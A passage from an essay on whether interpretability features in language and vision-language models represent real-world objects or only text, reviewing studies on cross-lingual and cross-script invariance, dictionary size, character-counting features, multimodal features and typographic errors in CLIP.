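A high share of multilingual features can also mean less than it seems to, because a feature can fire in many scripts without responding alike to a sentence and its translation. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* examines a model with 3.35 billion parameters that Cohere built for more than 70 languages. Of the 16,384 features in the dictionary, about 76 percent fire broadly across scripts, 6 percent mainly in one script and 1.4 percent mainly in one language. The 76 percent figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count.

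The count of features for single languages was even less stable. At first, 752 of the 941 features that seemed specific to one language were Irish, mainly because Irish dominated any count of activations. An average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English. When the researchers gave each language equal weight, only 226 such features remained, 93 of them Irish.

Some of these features are clearly about text. The dictionary's Thai features were as active when the model wrote fluent Thai falsehoods as when it wrote good Thai. One false answer described Ayutthaya, Thailand's former royal capital, as an Indian television actress. The comparison covered only 30 answers, so it could have missed a weak effect, but the result is what we would expect if these features track which language the model is writing.

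### One language in two scripts

A translation usually changes the language, the script and the wording at once. Serbian makes it possible to change the script alone, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one into the other letter by letter. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 sentences from news, travel and educational texts and prepared each one in English, Russian and Serbian in both scripts. Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison, for a total of 3,600 texts. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

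Karne fed the texts to Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and listed the features that were active on the last token of each text. The measure of similarity between two such lists is their Jaccard overlap. For sets of features $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

that is, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose an English sentence activates features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its Russian translation activates 3, 4, 5 and 6. They have three features in common out of six altogether, so the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5.

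The overlap can look low even when two sets share many features. The last column of this table therefore converts each result into the number of features two texts would share if each activated 20, which is about how many they actually activate.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 17 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | 15 |
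| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 13 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 11 |
| Those three and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

When only the meaning stays the same, the overlap is three times that of unrelated sentences. These figures are averages over all 62 layers. The overlap that averages 0.39 reaches 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and falls again towards the output, where the model has to produce words in a particular language. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, shows the same general pattern with lower overlap, such as 0.48 for the two Serbian scripts.

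These figures only partly support the premise, because they describe whole sets of features, and some of those features should change. A feature for Cyrillic letters, for example, should be active on the Cyrillic version of a Serbian text and inactive on the Latin version. That lowers the overlap but doesn't show whether features for bridges or diseases stay the same. We have to track a feature for a particular subject individually to learn whether it is invariant.

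### When a label stops fitting

Karne did this next. The features to follow had to pass two checks. First, they had to be active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Second, their labels had to describe a subject rather than, say, a script. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory in which language models write short descriptions of features after reading the texts that activate them most. If a label is right, the feature should respond to other versions of the same sentence as well. This table gives the percentage of cases in which it didn't:

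| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Russian original | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8 | 25.6 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the two Serbian versions average 30.1 percent, about four times the figure for the English paraphrase. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

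The fourfold gap is probably too large. Karne chose features because they responded to English and Russian, which favored those languages, and treats the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither script was used to choose the features. At layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, although the sentences were the same letter for letter.

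The most likely cause of the difference is how much of each kind of text the model saw. English is the main language of 40 to 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. Russian accounts for 6 to 7 percent and Serbian for less than 0.3 percent, and people mostly write Serbian in Latin letters online. Cyrillic Serbian breaks into more tokens than Latin Serbian, about 2.3 per word against 2.0, but this accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

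Human constancy is imperfect too, so a miss rate of a third doesn't by itself rule out that these features are about things. The pattern of the misses matters more. Someone who reads Cyrillic slowly will sometimes overlook a skier's name in it, but their thoughts about skiers are still about skiers. In the same way, a feature could be about skiers even if its miss rate depends on how much Serbian there is on the web. That dependence doesn't favour the textual reading either. Changing the script leaves each word among the same other words, so a feature that tracks which words occur together should be no more affected than a feature about skiers. On either reading, the explanation for the gap has to be that the model recognises words less well in a script it has rarely seen.

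Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand. In 92 percent of them, the label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly. But the concept in the label was present, even partly, in only 58 percent of the missed sentences. In the remaining cases, the feature had responded to the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain its supposed concept at all. One person made these judgements and the sample is small. Still, it means that we often can't tell whether a feature has failed to be invariant or whether we are wrong about which concept it represents.

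A 2026 study by Verma and colleagues, which Karne describes, found even less invariance. Rewriting text in languages such as Hindi in Latin letters activated a largely different set of features. Karne objects that such text is mostly artificial, so it is unfamiliar as well as being in another script. According to Schulte's theory, only forms that occurred in training count towards a feature's content, which makes Serbian the fairer test.

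### Paraphrases, added context and typos

Many features fail what should be the mildest test, rewording a sentence within one language. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured the probability that a feature active on one text is still active on a paraphrase. They worked mainly with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Common features, active on at least half of the sampled vectors, stayed active with a probability of 0.998 in the smallest dictionary and 0.956 in the largest. For rare features, active on between 0.5 and 5 percent of the vectors, the probabilities were 0.650 and 0.585 respectively.

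The result for common features isn't very informative, because a feature that is active on nearly everything will be active on a paraphrase whatever the paraphrase means. The rare features are more like the bridge feature, but even they are active much more often. A feature for one bridge must be active on far fewer than one token in 200, and Huang and colleagues left features that rare out of the averages because there were too few examples of each. The averages therefore don't show whether the decline continues for features as rare as the bridge feature.

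A paraphrase also isn't always a fair test. Huang and colleagues point out that some rare features may respond to a particular word or construction, so a paraphrase that removes it should stop them from activating.

Changing the text around a sentence seems to affect features more than changing the sentence itself. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 English prompts in six ways and examined 27 dictionaries for eight models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Two of the changes were small edits to punctuation or words. The other four altered the context or presentation, such as by adding an irrelevant sentence or putting the prompt in a different format. For each kind of change, they measured the average size of the shifts in feature strength that recurred in the same direction.

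Changes to a prompt's surroundings had a larger effect than small edits in all 27 dictionaries. For 997 of the 1,000 prompts, every such change had a larger effect than either kind of small edit. Mei and Ma always measured at the same word of the original prompt, so the difference doesn't come only from the features of an added sentence. But their method picks out the features that change most, so it shows that a prompt's surroundings shift some features a good deal, but not whether a feature for the prompt's subject would be among them.

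Typos change surface form more purely than paraphrases do, since they rarely alter what a sentence is about. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to study how far models generalise, picks a share of the words in a text and swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changes the capitals. It leaves numbers alone, because a typo in a number makes it a different number. Applying this procedure to text about the Golden Gate Bridge would show how the bridge feature responds to "Godlen Gate Brigde". It would also help distinguish the bridge feature from the feature for phrases containing "Golden Gate", whose activation should fall more.

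Most of the models in these experiments are small or a few years old. If the share of common features keeps growing with model size, as it did from the smaller model to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the numbers for today's largest models could be considerably higher.

### What depends on the dictionary

Even a single model has no one figure for how invariant its features are, because the figure depends on the dictionary. For example, the San Francisco feature of Claude 3 Sonnet became two features in a larger dictionary and eleven in the largest. If the model read an English passage about the city and its Chinese translation, both would activate the one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary, and their overlap on this subject would be 1. In the largest, the English passage might activate the first, second and third of the eleven features and the Chinese passage the second, third and fourth.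 They would then share two features out of four, and the overlap would be 0.5, even though the model is the same.

Karne found something similar when repeating the comparison with a dictionary sixteen times as large. Overlap fell for every kind of comparison, but the order of the comparisons and the way overlap varied with depth stayed nearly the same. So the finding that script matters less than language is fairly secure, but the figure of 0.39 is specific to one dictionary.

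In the autoencoders that Huang and colleagues studied, only the $k$ features with the highest scores can be active at once. Huang and colleagues varied $k$ and dictionary size separately, because their larger dictionaries also had a larger $k$. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the survival of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the number of features made almost no difference. Survival fell because a larger $k$ lets in many features whose scores are barely above the cutoff, and a slight rewording is enough to push them below it. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6 percent. Yet the larger $k$ gave a better dictionary by the usual measure, which is how accurately it reconstructs the model's activity.

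Some concepts have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets a feature depends heavily on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. Their dictionaries would be far too small to include a feature for a village like Ormley, which appears in only one sentence.

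The model may still represent such things by combining features. It could represent New York City with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. The combination would then stay the same across languages, but a researcher who followed either feature alone would miss it.

This is a problem for the claim that invariance makes a feature about a thing. If the claim is about dictionary entries, then a researcher who changes $k$ changes what the model's states are about, which can't be right. Content, like function, has to belong to a pattern in the model's own activity, and no dictionary can settle where one such pattern ends and the next begins. The claim that invariance is evidence of what a feature is about has less difficulty. If we know how each dictionary works, we can learn something from each even when their results differ, as we can from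 two thermometers that give different readings.

### Features for grammar

The experiments so far test whether features are invariant enough. A separate worry is that some features are clearly both invariant and not about anything outside language. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using annotated sentences from 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as gender, number or tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the activity in the model's middle layer. They then found the 32 features that influenced each classifier most.

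Up to half of these features were the same for a given concept in different languages. One of them, number 22,860, was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average performance of Llama 3's classifiers to 61 percent, which is near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it almost as much, to 64 percent. The classifiers therefore relied on a small set of features that work across many languages.

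Grammatical gender is the most telling of these concepts because it belongs to words. A German speaker calls the Golden Gate Bridge a "Brücke", which is feminine, and a French speaker calls the same bridge a "pont", which is masculine. A feature that responds to masculine nouns in fifteen languages stays the same across large differences in vocabulary and script, but what it responds to depends on how words combine with other words. Grammatical number and tense are less clear-cut, since plural nouns usually refer to several things and past-tense verbs to earlier events.

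There are two reasons for caution. The grammatical gender of words for people often matches the person's gender, so a gender feature may partly follow a fact about the world. A feature may also strongly influence fifteen classifiers without responding equally in fifteen languages. Still, it would be very strange to conclude from such a feature's stability that it is about a non-linguistic thing.

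### Counting characters

The clearest case of an invariant feature that is about text comes from predicting line breaks. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To predict where a line will break, a model needs to know how many characters the line already contains. It has to work this out itself, because it receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

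In one prompt, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the last line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with the space before it, so the model correctly predicts a line break. With "tin", the line would reach only 46, and the model writes the word instead of a line break.

Researchers found ten features that track the number of characters since the last line break, whichever words make up the line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. When the researchers replaced the activity that carries the count with the average activity for a different count, the model's prediction of whether the line would break changed. So these features are invariant across wordings, and the model uses them.

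To count the characters in a line, the model starts from the number of tokens since the last line break and the average token length, about four characters, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Several attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens, do this together. They find the start of the line by attending to the last line break.

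Gurnee and colleagues used this knowledge to build what they call visual illusions. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks the start of a changed section, so it is a sensible place to start counting. The researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the line's length. Some of the attention heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a line break. The researchers also tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction came mostly from code.

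This resembles the brightest-region system under uneven light. The model relies on the estimated length since the last marker, a property of its input that normally correlates with the length of the line. When the two differ, the model responds to the length since the marker. The count is therefore a real example of a state that can be wrong, judged by a standard that concerns only text.

It is unclear how common such mechanisms are. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar structures in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, using tasks such as tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found these structures when the model could compute the quantity from individual tokens. The structures were more complicated or incoherent when the model had to combine information from many positions or extract a meaning.

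None of this refutes Burge's idea that a constancy is enough for a state to represent whatever stays the same. In one respect, the counting features support it. The model receives tokens, which software makes from the characters on a line, and it has recovered a fact about those characters that it was never given. This may be the best example yet of a language model representing something beyond its proximal stimulus, the tokens.

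The argument for the bridge feature needs invariance to show that the feature is about the bridge itself. But the counting features show that a feature can stay the same across different words and still be about the text, in this case the number of characters in a line. We know this only because the researchers could count the characters and vary them independently of the words. Nobody has yet done the same for the bridge feature by varying the bridge independently of what people write about it.

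## What pictures and drawings made of text add

A feature's response to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge seems to be better evidence that the feature is about the bridge than its response to Chinese text about it. Translation tends to keep the pattern of neighbouring words that a textual category depends on, but a photograph usually contains no words. The bridge also makes the photograph look the way it does, whether or not anyone was discussing the bridge.

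How much better depends on how the pictures reach the model. Developers can train one model on pictures and text together, or attach an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, to a model trained only on text. A user can also type a drawing made of characters, in which case the model receives only text that depicts something.

### Neurons for a face and a name

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. A neuron in one patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

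The neuron was active when the screen showed something about Halle Berry, whether or not it showed her face. The patient surely didn't mistake the letters of her name for the actress. A state can respond to both a thing and its name without error, as long as its function is to register what the input is about and not what is physically there.

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Spider-Man isn't a kind of spider, so these inputs had only a word and some associations in common.

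### The bridge in photographs

Templeton and colleagues used only text to train the autoencoder that found the bridge feature, so it had no chance to learn which photographs go with which words. The link must come from Claude 3 Sonnet itself. Sonnet had learned from pictures in some form, because Anthropic released it as a model that accepts images, and a network can't use image patches until training has connected them with the rest of its activity. Anthropic hasn't said whether pictures were part of Sonnet's training from the start or were added only after it had learned from text.

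The photographs therefore don't show that training on text alone can produce a feature that pictures activate. But they count against the simplest textual reading, because the sceptic has to include pictures as well as passages in the category.

An unattended camera would also record the bridge without a writer in between. The feature would probably respond to its pictures, since they look much like other photographs of the bridge. But on Schulte's theory, only the forms that occurred in training count, and people chose to take most of the photographs online and often wrote captions for them. How much the camera helps therefore depends on training data that Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

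A feature that responds to pictures isn't necessarily for a physical thing, either. Templeton and colleagues examined three other features alongside the one for the bridge, and those also respond to relevant pictures. One of them is for brain sciences. A field of study can't be photographed, so pictures presumably activate this feature because they fit the topic.

### Shared features and separate ones

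Features that serve both pictures and text seem to be less common than the bridge example suggests, at least in the models that outside researchers can examine. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained dictionaries on CLIP and three other models that place pictures and text in a common space. For each feature they computed

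$$\text{modality score} = \frac{\text{mean strength on pictures}}{\text{mean strength on pictures} + \text{mean strength on text}}$$

which is 1 if only pictures activate the feature and 0 if only text does. Nearly all of the heavily used features scored close to 1 or close to 0.

The autoencoder may cause some of this separation, because it keeps only the features with the highest scores. Suppose a direction scores 5.2 on captions about a red bus and 4.8 on photographs of one, and the cutoff is 5. The feature will seem to respond only to text, although the direction fits both almost equally well. Consistent with this, Papadimitriou and colleagues found many directions that barely distinguish pictures from text.

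But the cutoff can't explain everything. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on pictures and another on captions, then compared the two directions for each of 65 object categories. The directions were about 60 degrees apart on average, whereas identical directions would be 0 degrees apart and unrelated ones about 90. A single dictionary will therefore tend to give one concept two features, one for pictures and one for text.

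In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that takes both images and text. They found features that combine how something looks with what it is, but only from around layer 20 of 34. Earlier features mostly responded to one kind of input. Even some late features grouped animals by appearance, responding alike to sea otters, seals and beavers. Yang and colleagues interpreted the features by hand and studied only this model.

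Dretske's argument from two senses applies only to a single state that either sense can produce. If a photograph of the bridge activates one feature and the name activates another, the argument applies at most to some later state that either feature can produce.

### An image encoder on a text model

Engineers can keep the weights of a text-trained language model fixed and train only a small adapter that feeds it the output of an image encoder. If a picture of a dog then activates features that the model already used for the word "dog", the model learned the features themselves from text alone.

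In 2023, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues found neurons deep in a text-trained model that responded to particular visual concepts and influenced the captions it produced, according to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025). In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study on a frozen Gemma 2 model, using dictionaries that other researchers had trained on its responses to text. They set aside very common features, took the three that responded most strongly to each picture, and had GPT-4o judge whether any of their labels matched something in the picture. Matches became much more frequent in the later layers and levelled off around layer 18 of 26.

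A feature that formed entirely from text can respond to the right pictures, but the language model may not be the part of the system that recognises what they show. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used an adapter with about 50 million parameters to connect an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen text model with 743 billion. Using only the adapter's output, a simple classifier could separate image patches showing an object from the background. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the encoder and adapter supply the concepts and the language model translates them into its own vocabulary.

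That conclusion fits a sceptic's view well. The adapter learned to produce input the language model could use by training on 131,072 conversations about pictures, which another model had written. If Bender and Koller's octopus had a device that sent it the signal for "coconut" whenever a coconut was in view, it could find coconuts, but only because the makers of the device knew what the signal stood for.

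Still, the model does use the adapter's output. In one experiment, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues took a direction that makes the word "cat" more probable and added it to the image patches that showed a dog. In at least 22 of 24 trials, "cat" became a more probable answer than "dog" to a question about the picture. The model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the change mainly affected the kind of animal. Adding the direction to the words of the question did not have this effect. The method also failed on three smaller models, although they had identified the animals correctly. Evidently, a model can answer correctly about pictures without a shared direction that can be steered in this way.

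*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. It examines LLaVA-Next, whose developers had trained the language model further on pictures. Steering the model with directions taken from other pictures changed its descriptions in sensible ways. For example, when a photograph of hay bales was steered towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Directions taken from words did no better than random ones. Human raters found that more features were shared between pictures and text in later layers, but erasing all the image vectors after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the descriptions, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped using the picture by then. If content depends on what a state does for the system, sharing that occurs after the system has stopped using the picture can't count for much.

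(An earlier LLaVA model gives a more favourable result. For most of the classes it examined, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found some overlap between the features most active on text and those most active on pictures, but describes these findings as preliminary.)

Recognising a dog also doesn't require perceptual constancy. In one test, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues had GLM-5.2 compare the reflectance of surfaces in a picture, which is what colour constancy is for. It answered 28.4 percent of the questions correctly with the pictures and 42.5 percent without them. A later model, GLM-5.3, coped well with moderate noise and with changes in brightness and colour when it answered exam-style questions about images. So these systems can identify what a picture shows despite much variation in the stimulus and still be poor at the constancies Burge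 has in mind.

### Faces made of characters

Text can also depict a face. SVG code describes a picture as a list of shapes, and ASCII art builds one from typed characters such as slashes and underscores. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, had Claude produce smiley faces in both formats and removed any comments that said what the parts were. They found that a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to prose about eyes in several languages also responded to the @ signs used as eyes in the ASCII face and to the small circles used as eyes in the SVG code.

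Drawing an eye in SVG code changes the surface form much more than translating a sentence about eyes does. A Chinese sentence about eyes will probably mention looking, lashes or tears, whereas an eye in SVG code is only a circle with a position, a radius and a colour. But programmers often label the parts of a drawing in their code, so the training text presumably contained many circles marked as eyes. The researchers could remove such labels from the test, but not from the model's training. The models may also have learned from pictures, since Anthropic's Claude models generally accept them as input.

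The feature depends heavily on context. A lone @ doesn't activate it, but two do after an underscore and a forehead made of slashes. In SVG, a circle for the face is enough context. The response also varies with the length of each ASCII line and the colour of the circles. This is a modest version of the second half of constancy, in which the same stimulus gets different responses when it stands for different things.

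Tarng and colleagues found features for eyes, noses and mouths in a more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the code for a drawing of a dog. The same features responded to the ASCII face. But they sometimes responded to the wrong parts of the dog drawing. The dog's ears and nose partly activated the eye feature, and when the researchers moved the code for the mouth's curves away from the code for the eyes, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar.

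Tarng and colleagues also tested whether features affect what a model draws. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley and asked for a similar picture. Normally it drew another smiley. When they suppressed a feature they call "say smile", it drew a frown, and with about half as much suppression it drew a straight mouth. Strengthening "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. They had found these features using plain sentences about smiles and cats, so the same feature affects both the word and the shape of a curve in code. However, "say smile" is mainly active on tokens that "smile" tends to follow. Features like this worked better for steering than those that respond to the parts of a drawing, so the study doesn't show that a feature that recognises an eye can also produce one. Tarng and colleagues present all of these results as preliminary.

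In their most useful experiment on the question of content, they moved the eyes above the rest of the face, and the eye feature stopped responding to them. In ASCII art this changes the picture, because the eyes now float above the head. In SVG it is less clear that the picture changes, since each circle keeps its coordinates when its line of code moves.

But software paints SVG shapes in the order in which the code lists them, and later shapes cover earlier ones. The smiley from the steering experiment, which appears to be the same drawing, has these parts along with a curve for the mouth:

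| Shape | Centre | Radius | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (50, 50) | 45 | yellow |
| Left eye | (35, 40) | 5 | black |
| Right eye | (65, 40) | 5 | black |

The farthest point of either eye from the centre of the face is at a distance of

$$\sqrt{15^2 + 10^2} + 5 \approx 23$$

which is well inside the face's radius of 45. If the face comes after the eyes, it covers them completely. The version with the moved eyes had a yellow fill too, so the edit almost certainly left a face with no visible eyes.

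The eyes being hidden can't be why the feature was silent, even though a feature about eyes should be silent when there are none to see. Activity at a token in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the face that hides the eyes came later. If the face had been only an outline, the eyes would have stayed visible, but the feature's response at those tokens would have been exactly the same.

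A human artist's drawing of a dog shows a clearer failure. Its code listed the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature responded. When the researchers moved the code for the nose after the code for the eyes, a nose feature did respond. The two versions probably look identical, since a nose and eyes don't normally overlap. Even if the versions look different, the original presumably had a visible nose.

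Someone who thinks these features are about noses and eyes can compare this with watching a person draw. We can't recognise a small circle on an empty page as a nose until more of the face is there, but that doesn't show that we lack the concept of a nose. Schulte's theory supports a second reply. Code usually has to list a filled face before its parts, or the face would hide them, so the unusual order falls outside the situations in which training shaped the feature. Both replies are fair, but we do see the early circle as a nose once the drawing is finished, and the study doesn't report whether the model ever does the same. Giving it the same code twice in a row would help test this, because the second copy of the nose would come after a complete dog.

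The textual reading explains the failure more directly. On this reading, the feature represents a role in a passage of code, roughly that of a small shape listed after other parts of a face. The content therefore includes the order of the code but not the look of the finished picture. This description mentions only text and predicts at least one of the surprising cases where the feature doesn't activate. The sceptic couldn't supply such a description for the bridge feature. But the textual reading doesn't cover prose about eyes, so the sceptic still has to say, without mentioning eyes, what a circle in a list of shapes has in common with a Chinese sentence about eyelids.

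If content depends on something other than invariance, what training rewarded matters more than the failure. When a model learns to predict SVG code, it is scored on predicting the next line, regardless of how the drawing would look on a screen. The drawing's appearance would matter if people rated the finished pictures, as they might in preference tuning, but these experiments used a base model of Sonnet 4.5, which hadn't been through that stage. Mandelkern and Linzen's appeal to the history of words doesn't help much here, because nobody uses the coordinates of a circle as a name for eyes.

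### When a label overrides the object

According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues also found that when they attached handwritten labels to objects, CLIP classified each object as the thing named on its label. In the best-known example, it classified an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod.

If CLIP's state means that an iPod is present, this is a plain misrepresentation, caused by misleading evidence. If it means "an iPod or the word 'iPod'", there is no mistake, because the word is there. CLIP's training suggests a third reading, that the state registers what a picture is about, as the Halle Berry neuron does. A photograph with the word "bakery" in it usually has a caption about a bakery, so responding to writing was nearly always the right way to match pictures with captions. On this reading, the note does make iPods part of what the picture is about, and the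 error arises only when a score that doesn't separate objects from words is used to decide which object is present.

I think this is the best account of the apple, but some states do appear to mix a word with a thing. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues took a dictionary trained on text and applied it to a model that accepts pictures. Of 100 pictures of clouds, 89 activated a feature labelled as terms for cloud computing. With a related dictionary, 80 activated a feature labelled as the word "cloud" in various contexts. A photograph of the sky isn't about data centres, and only an English word connects the two. The experiment was exploratory, and the automatic labels may be too narrow. Taken at face value, though, the result is stronger evidence of mixed content than the apple, because a shared topic can't explain it.

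Researchers have traced part of CLIP's problem to particular attention heads in the later layers of its image encoder. These heads carry information about writing into the vector that CLIP compares with captions. *QuISE* (2026) cites work by Joanna Materzyńska and colleagues that also attributes the errors to the encoder entangling written and visual concepts. The problem persists in newer models. *Not What You Asked For* cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading writing reduced accuracy by 26 percent on average.

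Xie and Alanwar tested how six vision-language models respond when a picture and a text disagree. An ideal observer would weight each source by its reliability. The models adjusted the weight they gave each source in the right direction, but only by 11 to 82 percent as much as they should have, and many of their answers copied the text. Xie and Alanwar compare a similar bias in robots to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in green. But those readers can still tell the word from the colour, and they usually name the colour correctly.

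The bridge feature may be like one part of such a reader. Suppose it responded as strongly to a picture of a bus with "Golden Gate Bridge" on its destination sign as to a photograph of the bridge. Then the feature couldn't by itself represent the bridge as being in the picture. The model might still tell the two pictures apart, since other features could register that one shows a bus.

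## Whether text statistics alone can produce the invariance

A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both English and Chinese connects two sets of tokens that have nothing in common. Text alone might explain this connection, though the more natural explanation is that both sets are about the bridge. Researchers can connect two vocabularies using only text, even when one belongs to a language that nobody has ever used to describe anything.

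### Matching words without a dictionary

Suppose we have a pile of English sentences and a pile of sentences in an unknown language. We pick four words from each and count how many sentences contain each pair of words:

| English pair | Sentences | Unknown pair | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge, cable | 50 | dop, pim | 48 |
| bridge, fog | 30 | dop, sek | 31 |
| cable, fog | 8 | pim, sek | 9 |
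| fog, tea | 5 | sek, rul | 5 |
| bridge, tea | 2 | dop, rul | 2 |
| cable, tea | 1 | pim, rul | 1 |

There are 24 ways to pair the four English words with the four unknown ones. For each way, which we can call $\pi$, we add up how far the counts disagree:

$$\text{mismatch}(\pi) = \sum_{i<j} \big|\,C_{ij} - C'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\,\big|$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the count for the English words $i$ and $j$, and $C'$ holds the counts for the words that $\pi$ pairs them with. If "dop" is "bridge", "pim" is "cable", "sek" is "fog" and "rul" is "tea", the mismatch is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The best of the other 23 pairings, which swaps "cable" and "fog", has a mismatch of 46. So "dop" is almost certainly the word for bridge, which we can infer from the counts without using a translation or seeing a bridge. The method would fail only for words whose companions are interchangeable, as those of "salt" and "pepper"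 might be.

Real vocabularies are far too large to try every pairing, so researchers give each word a vector based on the words it appears with, then look for a rotation that aligns one language's cloud of vectors with the other's. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) describe the method's history in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the clouds have similar shapes in different languages. They used a dictionary to fit a map between two languages and found that it also worked for words outside the dictionary. Later methods started from numerals alone, or from no dictionary at all. But the clouds turned out to be less alike than people had thought, especially for distantly related languages.

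Training a language model can have a similar result without a search for a rotation, because the same weights process both languages. If the vector for a Chinese word moves close to the vector for "bridge", what the network has learned about continuing English sentences about bridges also works for Chinese ones. Wu, Conneau and colleagues suggest that the two languages already have similarly shaped representations, and that the network saves capacity by aligning them.

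### A copy of English

The cleanest test of whether text statistics alone can produce the invariance uses two languages that differ only in their symbols. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a copy of English by shifting the code of every character in Wikipedia text by a large constant. They trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, on English and the copy together. Then they used examples only in the copy to teach it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It got 78.0 percent right in the copy and 77.5 percent right in ordinary English, and guessing would get about 33 percent in either.

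No one has ever used the copied language to name a real bridge, so its alignment with the original can't be due to two communities' having dealt with the same bridge. Two languages can therefore align even when only one of them has been used to talk about the world.

K and colleagues also paired the copy with real languages and damaged the text in two ways. In each case they taught the model the task in English or its copy and tested it in the real language:

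| Text used in training | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.9 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Words heavily shuffled within each sentence | 62.5 | 43.1 | 53.6 |
| Random words with the real language's frequencies | 35.4 | 36.3 | 34.4 |

Word frequency alone produces almost no alignment between languages. Shuffling the words within each sentence preserves which words occur together, and a good part of the alignment remains. Word order accounts for much of the rest. It matters even more for identifying the names of people and places, where shuffling reduced the score for Hindi from 62.9 to 2.9. This result is a reason for caution about the bridge feature, which often has to recognise a name.

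Shared weights matter much more than shared words in these models. When Wu and colleagues marked every word with its language, so that English had no words in common with French, Russian or Chinese, accuracy on the same task fell by only about one point. When the languages had separate word vectors and separate weights in six of the eight layers, accuracy for Russian and Chinese fell to about chance.

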